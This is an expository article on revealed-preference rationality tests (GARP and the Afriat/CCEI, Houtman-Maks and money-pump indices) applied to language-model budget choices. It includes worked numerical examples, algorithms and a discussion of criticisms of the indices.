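# Afriat efficiency indices and the statistical power of GARP tests on language-model budget choices

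## What does a budget test ask of a language model?

A budget test is an economics procedure that checks whether a set of choices is consistent with pursuing a single goal. A chooser receives a fixed budget and the prices of two goods, divides the budget between them, and repeats this at other prices, often 25 times in all. An analyst then works out whether the choices could all come from maximising one utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every combination of the two goods and gives preferred combinations higher numbers. The analyst does this by checking whether the choices satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). When they violate it, the analyst reports an index of how serious the violation is, most often the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), also known as the Afriat efficiency index after the economist Sydney Afriat.

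Economists have used the method on household purchases, on laboratory subjects, on children, and on monkeys, rats and pigeons. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied it to a language model by giving budgets to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT and has long since been replaced. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes the same check as a general tool for evaluating and training models, because the analyst compares the model's choices only with one another and so needs no answer key. "Rational" in this literature means only that the choices are consistent with one another, so a rational set of choices may still be foolish.

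### From a prompt to a set of data

In the format that Chen and colleagues used, an opening message tells the model to act as a human decision maker and to use its best judgment. A second message explains that in every round there are 100 points to invest in two assets, A and B, and that each asset has a 50% chance of being the one that pays. Each round then states two returns and asks for an allocation. Stripped of the investment story, one round looks like this:

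> You have 100 points to divide between A and B. In this round, each point put into A returns 1 unit of A, and each point put into B returns 0.5 units of B. How many points do you put into A, and how many into B?

Chen and colleagues also used the same arithmetic with A and B standing for money today and money in a month, for money to oneself and money to a stranger, and for meat and tomatoes. Only the two returns changed from round to round. They drew these at random between 0.1 and 1, with at least one no lower than 0.5.

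Suppose that the model answers 20 points for A and 80 for B. To turn this into economic data, let one point return M units of A or N units of B. One unit of A then costs 1/M points, and one unit of B costs 1/N points. These are the prices, and the income is 100 points. The chosen bundle is the number of points given to each good multiplied by that good's return. If M = 1 and N = 0.5, the prices are 1 and 2, and the bundle is 20 units of A and 40 units of B, written (20, 40). This bundle costs 20 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 100, so it lies on the budget line, the set of all bundles that use up the budget exactly.

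A round is one such decision, and a run is the set of rounds from which an analyst computes one index. The run below has three rounds with invented answers and also serves as the worked example for the indices.

| Round | Returns (M, N) | Prices (1/M, 1/N) | Points to A and B | Chosen bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 2) | 20 and 80 | (20, 40) |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) | 70 and 30 | (35, 30) |
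| 3 | (0.8, 0.8) | (1.25, 1.25) | 50 and 50 | (40, 40) |

The test uses only prices and bundles. It ignores the order of the rounds and any reasons the model writes alongside its numbers, so "choice" here means only the allocation in the model's answer. When GPT-3.5-Turbo declined to answer, Chen and colleagues left the response out of the analysis.

The test also treats every answer in a run as coming from one decision maker. But a prompt can assign a language model a different role each time, and nobody should expect a model that plays a retired teacher in one round and a hedge fund manager in the next to show one set of preferences. Andrews recommends fixing the role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that batch.

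### Revealed preference and GARP

In revealed preference theory, if the model chose bundle x in a round in which it could also have afforded bundle y, the choice counts as evidence that x ranks at least as high as y. Economists then call x directly revealed preferred to y. In symbols, the condition is p·y ≤ p·x, where p stands for the prices in that round and p·x is the cost of x at those prices. The relation is strict if y would have cost less than x, because the model could have bought y and used the leftover points to buy more of both goods.

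We can also infer preferences from chains of choices. If x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is indirectly revealed preferred to z, even if the model could not afford z in the round where it chose x. "Revealed preferred" without a qualifier can mean either directly or indirectly.

Under GARP, these rankings must not contradict each other. If x is revealed preferred to y, the model must not have chosen y in a round where x cost strictly less than y. Every violation of GARP is a violation cycle, a chain of revealed preferences that returns to its start and contains at least one strict step.

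Checking the example requires the cost of every bundle at every round's prices.

| | Bundle 1 (20, 40) | Bundle 2 (35, 30) | Bundle 3 (40, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At round 1 prices | 100 | 95 | 120 |
| At round 2 prices | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| At round 3 prices | 75 | 81.25 | 100 |

In round 1 the model chose bundle 1, although bundle 2 would have cost only 95 points, so bundle 1 is strictly revealed preferred to bundle 2. In round 2 it chose bundle 2, although bundle 1 would have cost only 80 points. This gives the opposite ranking, so the two choices together violate GARP.

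The contradiction is easier to see if we spend the spare points. In round 1 the model could have had (40, 30), which has more A than bundle 2 and as much B, but it took (20, 40). In round 2 it could have had (30, 40), which has more A than bundle 1 and as much B, but it took (35, 30). If more of a good is always better, then (20, 40) is at least as good as (40, 30), which is better than (35, 30), which is at least as good as (30, 40), which is better than (20, 40). The chain starts and ends with the same bundle, so a utility function would have to give that bundle a higher number than itself, which is impossible. The model went wrong by putting most of its points into the good with the poorer return in both rounds.

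Round 3 is not involved in this. Bundle 3 was chosen when both of the others were affordable, so it is revealed preferred to both. But it would have cost 120 points in both round 1 and round 2, so neither of the other bundles is revealed preferred to it, and no chain of preferences leads back to it.

### What Afriat's theorem establishes

A utility maximiser who always wants more cannot violate GARP, for the reason just given. The surprising part is the converse, which Afriat proved in 1967. For any finite set of prices and chosen bundles, his theorem makes three statements equivalent:

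1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, one pair for each round t and with every λₜ greater than zero, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of rounds s and t. These are the Afriat inequalities.
3. There is a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function for which every chosen bundle is at least as good as anything else the budget allowed in that round.

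In the second statement, uₜ is the utility of the bundle chosen in round t, and λₜ is the value of one extra point in that round. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s costs than bundle t at round t prices. If bundle s was cheaper, the term is negative, and the inequality holds only if the utility of bundle s is lower by at least the value of the points saved.

For rounds 1 and 2 of the example the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 5λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 20λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −5λ₁ − 20λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive. Rounds 1 and 3 taken alone cause no such trouble. The values u₁ = −25, λ₁ = 1.25, u₃ = 0 and λ₃ = 1 satisfy their inequalities, and Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, show how to build a utility function from such numbers: compute uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) for each round and take the smallest result. For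 a bundle with a units of A and b units of B, this gives

U(a, b) = the smaller of 1.25a + 2.5b − 150 and 1.25a + 1.25b − 100.

The round 1 choice, (20, 40), scores −25, and the round 3 choice, (40, 40), scores 0. In each round, no bundle within the budget scores higher, so both choices are optimal. They remain optimal if λ₁ is 2 instead of 1.25, which gives a different utility function with different trade-offs between A and B. As Andrews notes, many utility functions may fit the same finite set of choices.

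The theorem therefore shows that a suitable function exists for choices that satisfy GARP, but not how the model made them. The model may not contain or consult such a function, or weigh A against B at all, because any procedure whose outputs satisfy GARP will pass. Chen and colleagues accordingly write that language models can "act as if they are rational decision makers", and they list the underlying mechanisms among the things they did not study. A pass also doesn't show that the model's objective is good, since, as Andrews stresses, a model can satisfy every axiom of this kind with a terrible one.

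GARP is sufficient as well as necessary, so if a model passes, no other analysis of the same prices and bundles could show that it fails to maximise some increasing utility function. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function, for which all bundles are equally good, would fit any choices, so the test can rule out choices only if we assume that more is better. Also assuming concavity, which roughly means a taste for mixtures over extremes, adds nothing testable, because if any increasing utility function fits the choices, a concave one does too.

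The theorem also assumes that goods can be bought in any quantity, while a model may answer in whole points. Dziewulski and colleagues give a case in which a utility maximiser violates GARP only because the goods come in whole units. With 100 points to divide, this exception is narrow. If a rejected bundle would have left at least one point unspent, some whole-point allocation offered at least as much of both goods and more of one. Rounding can therefore explain a contradiction between two rounds only when one of the two rejected bundles would have left less than one point unspent. In the example, they would have left 5 and 20 points, so rounding does not explain the contradiction.

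### Why two goods need only pairwise checks

GARP rules out cycles of any length, and a run of 25 rounds contains a vast number of possible chains. With two goods, though, the analyst only needs to compare pairs of rounds. If no two rounds contradict each other directly, there is no cycle of three or more rounds either, so 300 pairwise comparisons are enough to test a 25-round run. Dziewulski and colleagues trace the result to Rose (1958) and to Banerjee and Murphy (2006), who turned it into an algorithm for experimental data in *A simplified test for preference rationality of two-commodity choice*.

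The case of three bundles shows why. With A plotted horizontally and B vertically, each budget is a straight line sloping downwards, and the affordable bundles lie on or below it. Leaving ties aside, suppose that x is directly revealed preferred to y, y to z, and z to x, with no contradiction within any pair. Let y be the bundle with the most A, which is always possible by rotating the labels around the cycle. Bundle y was affordable when x was chosen, but x was not affordable when y was chosen, because otherwise the two choices would contradict each other. So x's budget line is above y's at both bundles and, since both lines are straight, everywhere between them.

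That leaves two places for z. If z lies horizontally between x and y, it is below y's line and hence below x's line too. Then x and z are each revealed preferred to the other, so those two choices contradict each other. If z lies to the left of x, the same reasoning puts y's line above z's line all the way from z to y. Since x is above y's line, it is also above z's line, so x was unaffordable in z's round and there is no cycle.

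With three goods the budgets are planes, and checking only pairs of rounds is no longer enough. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2019), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, reproduce an example with prices (4, 1, 5), (5, 4, 1) and (1, 5, 4) and chosen bundles (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4). Each chosen bundle costs 22 in its own round. At the same prices, the bundle chosen in the next round would have cost 13 and the remaining one 25, counting the first round as next after the third. The first bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, although no two rounds conflict. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, value three-good budgets partly because they can distinguish a cycle like this from a plain reversal between two rounds. A two-good test of a language model cannot make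 that distinction, because every violation it finds includes at least one pair of rounds in direct conflict.

Comparing rounds in pairs also shows where on the budget lines a conflict can arise. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, draw two crossing lines and mark one segment on each; choices violate GARP only when both fall on the marked segments. In the example, the lines of rounds 1 and 2 cross where a bundle holds 33⅓ units of each good. The model's choices conflict only if it puts fewer than 33⅓ points into A in round 1 and fewer than 33⅓ points into B in round 2. Each of these segments is one third of its line.

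A GARP test gives only a pass or a fail. It doesn't measure how large a violation is or how surprising it is to find none. The model in the example fails, but it would also have failed if it had passed up savings of 2 and 3 points instead of 5 and 20. If it had passed, we wouldn't know whether that was an achievement, because two answers can fall outside the marked segments for many reasons.

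## How is the critical cost efficiency index computed, and what does 0.95 mean?

An analyst can measure how severely choices violate GARP by shrinking the budgets. In the three-round example, the model chose bundle 1 in round 1 although bundle 2 would have cost only 95 points. If we count a bundle as rejected only when it would have cost 90 points or less, bundle 2 no longer counts as rejected in that round, and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is the share of every budget that the analyst can keep before a contradiction appears.

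### GARP at efficiency level e

Let the efficiency level e be a number between 0 and 1. At level e, bundle x is directly revealed preferred to bundle y if y would have cost at most e times what the model spent on x, that is, if p·y ≤ e(p·x). The relation is strict if the inequality is strict. As before, x is revealed preferred to y if a chain of direct relations leads from x to y. A run satisfies GARP at level e if, whenever x is revealed preferred to y at that level, y is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to x. At e = 1 this is ordinary GARP. Fewer comparisons count as e falls, so a run that passes at one level also passes at every lower level. The CCEI is the supremum of the levels at which the run passes.

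Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, describes 1 − e as a margin of error. If e is 0.90 and the rejected bundle would have cost 5% less than the chosen one, the analyst does not conclude that the consumer preferred the chosen one. Afriat's theorem extends to this weaker form of GARP. Polisson and Quah (2024) explain in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that a run satisfies GARP at level e exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing utility function ranks every chosen bundle at least as high as any bundle that cost no more than e times the budget in that round.

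### The algorithm

For a run of T rounds, the computation goes as follows.

1. Compute the cost of every chosen bundle at every round's prices. Divide each cost by what the model spent in the round that supplied the prices. The result is a cost ratio, r(t, s), for bundle s at round t prices.
2. Pick a value of e and draw a link from t to s wherever r(t, s) ≤ e.
3. Extend the links to chains with Warshall's algorithm. Take each round k in turn, and wherever there are links from t to k and from k to s, add a link from t to s. Once every round has served as k, t links to s whenever any chain leads from t to s.
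4. Look for a strict reversal, which is a link from t to s together with r(s, t) < e. If there is one, the run fails at this level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at other values of e until the CCEI is as precise as required.

For step 5, Varian describes a binary search that he credits to the economists Houtman and Maks. The search starts at e = 1. If the run fails there, the next value tested is 0.5, followed by 0.75 if the run passes or 0.25 if it fails. Each further test halves the remaining interval. After n halvings the answer is within 1/2ⁿ of the true index, so ten halvings give an error below 0.001.

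Computing the CCEI exactly takes little more work, because the links change only when e crosses one of the cost ratios. The CCEI must therefore be either 1 or one of the ratios below 1. A run of 25 rounds has at most 600 such ratios. The analyst can sort them and find the critical one by binary search, testing values of e between neighbouring ratios, in about ten tests.

Step 3 takes the most time because it runs three nested loops over all rounds. Testing one value of e therefore takes on the order of T³ operations, and the full search over sorted ratios takes on the order of T³ log T. With T = 25 rounds, T³ is 15,625, and an ordinary computer finishes the search in a fraction of a second.

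### Why the example scores 0.95

All three budgets in the example are 100 points, so each cost ratio is the cost divided by 100. Four ratios are below 1: 0.95 for bundle 2 in round 1, 0.80 for bundle 1 in round 2, and 0.75 and 0.8125 for bundles 1 and 2 in round 3. The run fails at e = 1. In the binary search, it passes at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375 and fails at 0.96875 and 0.953125, so the CCEI is between 0.9375 and 0.953125. The search over ratios gives the exact value, 0.95, because the run fails everywhere between 0.95 and 1 and passes everywhere between 0.8125 and 0.95.

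At exactly 0.95, the run still fails GARP. The round 1 budget shrinks to 95 points, exactly the cost of bundle 2, so the link from round 1 to round 2 still holds, but only weakly. The link from round 2 back to round 1 is strict because bundle 1 costs only 80 points in round 2. At 0.9499, bundle 2 costs more than the reduced round 1 budget, so the first link no longer holds and the run passes.

A violation cycle disappears as soon as one of its links does, and the first link to go is the one with the largest cost ratio, where the model passed up the smallest saving. For a run that violates GARP, this gives

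CCEI = the minimum, over all violation cycles, of the largest cost ratio in the cycle.

The cycle in the example breaks at its smallest saving, the 5% in round 1, so the 20% saving that the model passed up in round 2 has no effect on the score. If the model had put all 100 points into B in round 1, its bundle would have been (0, 50), which costs 50 points at round 2 prices. The saving passed up in round 2 would then have risen from 20% to 50%, but the CCEI would still be 0.95.

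With two goods, comparing rounds in pairs is enough to decide whether a run satisfies GARP, but it is not enough to compute the CCEI. Take three new rounds with 100 points each:

| Round | Returns | Points to A and B | Chosen bundle | Cost of bundles 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0 and 100 | (0, 80) | 100, 80, 86.75 |
| 2 | (0.64, 0.9) | 100 and 0 | (64, 0) | 88.9, 100, 78.6 |
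| 3 | (0.1, 1) | 34 and 66 | (3.4, 66) | 80, 640, 100 |

The conflict between rounds 1 and 2 disappears when e drops below 0.889, and the conflict between rounds 1 and 3 when it drops below 0.8675. Rounds 2 and 3 do not conflict. The cycle from round 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 has ratios of 0.80, 0.786 and 0.80, so it remains until e drops below 0.80, which is the correct CCEI. Checking only pairs would give 0.8675, so the chains in step 3 are necessary even in a two-good test.

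### The usual reading and the 0.95 cut-off

Economists usually read 1 − CCEI as the share of the budget that the chooser wasted. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990), Varian writes that the index allows the consumer to "waste" this fraction of income at each observation. Dembo and colleagues (2026) more cautiously write that the decision maker forgoes "up to" this fraction. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) conclude from the purchases of Danish households that they appear to waste, on average, almost half of their day-to-day consumption budget.

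The custom of treating 0.95 as good enough also goes back to Varian. He did not derive the threshold and wrote that he chose it "perhaps for sentimental reasons". He reanalysed the choices of 38 long-term hospital patients who earned tokens and spent them on items such as cigarettes and candy, over seven weeks in which prices varied. Nine patients violated GARP, with CCEIs between 0.81 and 0.99, and four were below 0.95. Varian also calculated a separate efficiency figure for each patient in each week, and only five of these figures were below 0.95.

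The sentiment presumably concerns the 5% level of significance tests. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian calls 5% the "magic number" of such tests and suggests it as a reasonable bound on how far a firm may fall short of optimal profit or cost. In a significance test, 5% is the probability of a result at least that extreme if only chance is at work, but a CCEI of 0.95 corresponds to no particular probability, because random choosers may reach it often or rarely, depending on the budgets. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, avoids a fixed cut-off for this kind of index. He gave each of nearly 40 language models 161 rounds of moral questions, and a model passed at the 5% level if its index exceeded those of 95% of datasets with randomised choices from the same options.

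### Echenique's criticism

The economist Federico Echenique disputes interpreting the index as a measure of waste. In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), he argues that the index is hard to interpret, that it can disagree with other plausible measures of irrational behaviour, and that a chooser with less stable preferences can score higher.

Points are wasted if the model could have had the same utility for less, so measuring waste requires a utility function. But when a run violates GARP, no utility function explains all of its choices. We have to supply one ourselves, and the amount wasted depends on which one we supply. In the example, suppose the model ranks (20, 40) at least as high as (35, 30). Then its mistake was in round 2, where it spent 100 points although 80 would have bought something as good. If it instead ranks (35, 30) at least as high as (20, 40),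 its mistake was in round 1, where 95 points would have been enough. We can't tell from the data which ranking is right. A CCEI of 0.95 corresponds to the second, which implies less waste.

The ranking of choosers can also go wrong. Imagine two models that each have a changeable taste. In any one round a model gives good A a weight w and maximises aʷb¹⁻ʷ, where a and b are the amounts of the two goods. The best choice for this utility function is always to spend the share w of the budget on A. In rounds 1 and 2 of the original example:

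| | Weight on A in round 1 | Weight on A in round 2 | Cost of bundle 2 in round 1 | Cost of bundle 1 in round 2 | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.20 | 0.70 | 95 | 80 | 0.95 |
| Model Q | 0.02 | 0.68 | 98 | 53 | 0.98 |

Model P is the chooser from the original example. Model Q's preferences change more between the rounds, and in round 2 it passes up a saving of 47 points, while P passes up 20. Yet Q has the higher CCEI, because it passes up almost no saving in the other round. Any measure that added up the losses around the cycle would rate P as more consistent. A rise in CCEI from 0.95 to 0.98 could therefore occur even if a model's preferences had become less stable.

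### What can be said for the index

Polisson and Quah mention Echenique's criticism and answer that they "do not see any interpretive difficulties with this index". Their defence gives the notion of waste a precise meaning. For any utility function, we can ask how much less the chooser could have spent in each round while still reaching the utility of the bundle it chose. A CCEI of 0.95 then implies two things:

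- For some continuous, strictly increasing utility function, the chooser could not have saved materially more than 5% in any round.
- For every such function, there is at least one round in which the chooser could have saved 5%, or as close to 5% as makes no difference.

1 − CCEI is the loss in the worst round, under the utility function that makes this worst loss as small as possible. In the example, any utility function must rank one of the two bundles at least as high as the other, so it implies a loss of at least 20 points in round 2 or at least 5 in round 1. The worst loss is therefore at least 5 points, and some functions bring it as close to 5 as we like. The average loss over a run may be much smaller, since most rounds may involve no loss. A less favourable utility function may imply much larger losses in some rounds.

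For household purchases, the saving is money the shopper could have spent on goods outside the data. A language model in a budget test has nothing else to spend its points on, so the saving is hypothetical. For laboratory subjects, Polisson and Quah imagine the experimenter handing out a smaller budget. If the subject's choices are exactly consistent, there is a utility function under which any budget cut in any round would leave the subject worse off. If the CCEI is 0.95, then under every utility function there is at least one round in which the experimenter could cut the budget by nearly 5% and the subject could still buy a bundle as good as the one it chose.

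Another defence interprets the index in terms of perception instead of waste. In *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* (2020), Dziewulski calls the index ad hoc but shows that it is equivalent to a just-noticeable difference, the amount by which two options must differ before the chooser can tell them apart. On this reading, a low score indicates that the chooser has difficulty telling bundles apart, not necessarily that they are careless with money.

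The CCEI is also easy to compute, and Polisson and Quah point out that the same definition works for narrower families of utility functions, such as expected utility. Andrews values its continuity, meaning that a small change in a model's answers changes the score only a little, which is useful if 1 − CCEI is used as a penalty in training.

These replies settle what the CCEI means, but they don't solve the problem of using it to rank models. When each model is judged by the utility function that fits it best, model Q wastes a smaller share of its budget in its worst round than model P does, but this is a poor guide to which model has more consistent preferences. It is safest to treat a CCEI as a bound on how well the choices fit some utility function, and to report the size and number of the other contradictions beside it.

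### When a score of 1 hides a violation

A CCEI of 1 does not guarantee that a run satisfies GARP. Consider two rounds in which A has the same return:

- With returns (0.8, 1), the model puts all 100 points into A and gets (80, 0).
- With returns (0.8, 0.4), it puts 50 points into each good and gets (40, 20).

When it chose (80, 0), the other bundle would have cost 70 points, so (80, 0) is strictly revealed preferred to (40, 20). When it chose (40, 20), the bundle (80, 0) would have cost exactly 100 points, so (40, 20) is revealed preferred to (80, 0). Together, these comparisons violate GARP. But the second comparison is a tie, so it no longer counts when e is below 1. The run therefore passes at every level below 1, and its CCEI is 1. The 30 points that the model passed up do not affect the score.

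In general, a run that violates GARP still has a CCEI of 1 if every violation cycle contains a tie. Murphy and Banerjee (2014), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, call these cases cost efficient violations and found that they made up most violations in three of the four studies they reviewed. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) describes the same fault in many standard indices, which can give a perfect score to data that no well-behaved utility function explains. It nevertheless concludes that these indices are "essentially accurate" in a sense it defines precisely.

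Andrews gives conditions under which the problem goes away. His Lemma 1 assumes the following:

1. The analyst draws the prices independently for each round from a continuous distribution, one with a probability density.
2. Each choice depends only on the prices and income of its own round, and income is either fixed or drawn independently of the prices.
3. Every choice uses up the whole budget.

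When prices are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one, the CCEI equals 1 if and only if the run satisfies GARP. A tie occurs when bundle s costs exactly the budget at round t's prices, so that pₜ·xₛ = 100. With two goods, the price pairs that satisfy this equation form a line. Bundle s was chosen without regard to round t's prices, and a continuous distribution gives any single line a probability of zero. A run has finitely many pairs of rounds, so the probability of a tie anywhere is also zero. Without ties, every link in a violation cycle has a cost ratio below 1. The CCEI cannot exceed the largest of these ratios, so it is below 1 too.

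Data from language models can fail each of these conditions. A prompt states returns to a limited number of digits, so the prices are never continuous. If returns range from 0.1 to 1 and the prompt gives two decimals, there are 91 possible values. A run of 25 rounds will then contain, on average, more than three pairs with the same return on A. If the model puts everything into A in one round of such a pair, a tie follows, as in the example above. Round-number allocations are not a problem on their own, because the lemma allows any allocation rule that depends only on the current round, including one that always gives multiples of ten. Ties become likely when round-number allocations and rounded prices occur together. Stating the returns to more decimals makes ties rarer.

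The second condition holds if every round starts a fresh conversation. If 25 rounds share one conversation, the model can see earlier prices and answers when it chooses, and the proof no longer applies. The model could then choose the one bundle that exactly uses up both the current budget and an earlier one. This is unlikely to happen by accident, so rounded prices are the more probable source of ties. Andrews also suggests letting a second model devise new budgets in response to earlier results. The prices would then no longer be independent, and he notes that the lemma's conditions limit how an analyst may generate the problems.

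A model that must state both allocations may violate the third condition by giving numbers that do not add up to 100. Seror let his models choose from 100 ready-made options in each round because language models often make simple arithmetic errors. In a two-good test, the researcher can simply ask for the points in A and assign the rest to B.

An analyst who already has the prices and bundles can avoid these problems, because the first test in the binary search, at e = 1, is the GARP test itself. Reporting its result next to the CCEI reveals any violation the CCEI misses, provided that the software handles ties exactly. Floating-point arithmetic may turn a cost of 100 into 99.99999999999999 or 100.00000000000001, so that a tie is counted as strict or missed altogether. Using fractions avoids these rounding errors. Andrews also points to money-pump indices, which are positive exactly when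 GARP fails, although they can jump after a small change in the choices.

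## What do the Houtman-Maks and money-pump indices add?

When a run violates GARP, its CCEI depends only on a single link between two rounds. The Houtman-Maks index (HMI) counts the rounds that contradict one another, and the money-pump index (MPI) totals the savings the model missed on all the links of a cycle.

### Dropping rounds instead of shrinking budgets

The HMI is the largest share of rounds that together satisfy GARP. In the original three-round example, rounds 1 and 2 contradict each other, and round 3 conflicts with neither. Dropping either round 1 or round 2 leaves a consistent pair, so the HMI is 2/3. It would also be 2/3 if the model had passed up savings of 0.5 and 2 points instead of 5 and 20.

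Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, define the HMI and the CCEI in the same terms. Each round t has an efficiency level eₜ. The level must be the same in all rounds for the CCEI, while for the HMI each level must be either 0 or 1, and the analyst looks for as many 1s as possible. A round at level 0 has no budget left, so its choice is not ranked above any other and no cycle can pass through it.

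In a run of 25 rounds, the HMI has only 25 possible values, from 0.04 to 1. If a single pair of rounds conflicts, the HMI is 0.96, whatever the size of the conflict. But the HMI can help to locate a fault. If there is only one round whose removal makes the rest consistent, the answer in that round is the one to inspect. In the three-round example there are two such rounds, so the HMI does not single out either.

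### How hard is the HMI to compute?

The obvious method is to test every subset of rounds. A run of 25 rounds has 33,554,432 subsets, and each extra round doubles the number. The general problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the number of rounds would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that have no known fast solution.

Cherchye and colleagues prove this by translating the independent set problem into budget choices. That problem starts with a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and asks for the largest group of points with no line between any two. They create one round for each point, in which the consumer buys one unit of that round's own good at a price of 1. Another round's good costs almost nothing if a line joins the two points, and 2 otherwise. Two rounds then contradict each other exactly when a line joins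 their points, so the largest consistent subset of rounds gives the largest independent set. The same translation shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the true HMI, unless all the problems in that family have fast solutions.

This proof needs as many goods as rounds. Boodaghians and Vetta, in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, show that the problem is still hard with three goods but can be solved in polynomial time with two. With two goods, every violation includes a pair of rounds in direct conflict, so it is enough to remove at least one round from each conflicting pair. If each round is a point and a line joins each conflicting pair, the task is to find the smallest set of points that touches every line. This is also hard for arbitrary graphs, but they prove that, leaving ties aside, two-good data always produce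 a perfect graph, for which a polynomial-time method has long been known. The longer chains that the CCEI requires don't matter here, because the HMI keeps every remaining budget at full size.

In practice, analysts use integer programming. Let dₜ be 1 if the analyst keeps round t and 0 if not. With two goods and 25 rounds, the problem is to

maximise d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₅, subject to dₛ + dₜ ≤ 1 for every conflicting pair s and t.

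There are at most 300 such constraints. The solver first allows fractional values, which gives an upper limit on how many rounds it can keep. It then fixes one variable at 0 or 1, solves again, and abandons any branch whose limit is no better than the best whole-number solution so far. With three or more goods, the solver must remove at least one round from every violation cycle, including the longer ones. Finding the smallest set of rounds to remove is a set-covering problem. Dean and Martin reduce problems of this type to set covering in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*.

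Computing time is not an obstacle at this size. *Consistent Subsets* (2015) gives a fast approximate method for two goods and an integer programme for any number of goods. In *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming*, Demuynck and Rehbeck needed less than three seconds for each index they computed on existing experimental data. Hjertstrand and Demetry (2023), in an article also titled *Consistent Subsets*, introduce a Stata command. The Python package prefgraph computes the exact HMI for up to 100 rounds and uses a faster "greedy" method beyond that. According to a comment in its code, the greedy method causes "wild over-removal". It drops many more rounds than necessary, which makes the chooser look less consistent than it is. Anyone reporting an HMI should therefore state whether it is exact.

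### The money pump

The economists Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced the money-pump index in 2011. Take a violation cycle and number its rounds so that each bundle is directly revealed preferred to the next, and the last to the first. The index of the cycle is

MPI = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where both sums run over the rounds of the cycle and the first round counts as next after the last. The numerator adds up the savings that the chooser passed up, and the denominator is what it spent in those rounds. In the three-round example, the savings were 5 and 20 points and the spending was 200 points, so the MPI is (5 + 20)/200 = 0.125.

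Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, explains the name by imagining a trader who sells the chooser "upgrades". Suppose the model holds bundle 2 and the trader holds bundle 1.

1. At round 1 prices, the model paid 100 points for bundle 1 when bundle 2 cost 95. It should therefore be willing to give the trader bundle 2 and 5 points in return for bundle 1.
2. At round 2 prices, the model paid 100 points for bundle 2 when bundle 1 cost 80. It should therefore be willing to give the trader bundle 1 and 20 points in return for bundle 2.

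Each side now holds the bundle it started with, and the trader has gained 25 points. The trader can repeat the cycle as long as the model's choices stay the same. Nobody carries out these trades in a budget test, so the MPI measures the size of a contradiction and does not predict a loss.

When every budget is 100 points, the MPI of a cycle is the average share of the budget that the model could have saved on each link. The CCEI depends on the smallest share in the cycle. Since an average cannot be smaller than its smallest term, the largest MPI in a run is at least 1 − CCEI. In the example, 1 − CCEI is 0.05, and the MPI is 0.125 because it also includes the 20-point saving.

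The MPI reverses the CCEI's ranking of the two models with unstable tastes that illustrated Echenique's criticism. Model Q has the higher CCEI, but it passed up savings of 2 and 47 points, so its MPI is 0.245, compared with 0.125 for model P. The MPI also detects the violation that the CCEI missed because of a tie. The savings there were 30 and 0 points, so the MPI is 0.15, and the HMI is 1/2.

### Mean, median, maximum and minimum

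A run with several violation cycles has several MPIs, and the analyst has to combine them. The second three-round run, whose CCEI is 0.80, has three cycles:

| Cycle | Savings passed up | MPI |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 20 and 11.1 | 0.156 |
| Rounds 1 and 3 | 13.25 and 20 | 0.166 |
| Rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 20, 21.4 and 20 | 0.205 |

The mean is 0.175, the median 0.166, the maximum 0.205 and the minimum 0.156. The longest cycle gives the maximum, so checking only pairs of rounds would miss it, even though there are only two goods.

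Echenique, Lee and Shum recommended the mean or median money-pump index across violation cycles. Both depend on every violation cycle in the run, and 25 rounds allow about 1.2 trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Computing either exactly is NP-hard, so *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, 2013) proposed the maximum and minimum, which take polynomial time to compute.

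They adapted an algorithm by the computer scientist Richard Karp that finds the cycle with the best average without listing the cycles. With equal budgets it works as follows. Let Fₖ(v) be the largest total saving on any chain of exactly k links that ends at round v, with F₀(v) = 0. The analyst finds Fₖ by adding one link to the best chains of length k − 1. With T rounds, the largest average saving per link is

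the maximum over v of the minimum over k < T of [F_T(v) − Fₖ(v)] / (T − k).

Dividing it by the budget of 100 points gives the maximum MPI. A run of 25 rounds has at most 600 links, so 25 steps take at most 15,000 additions.

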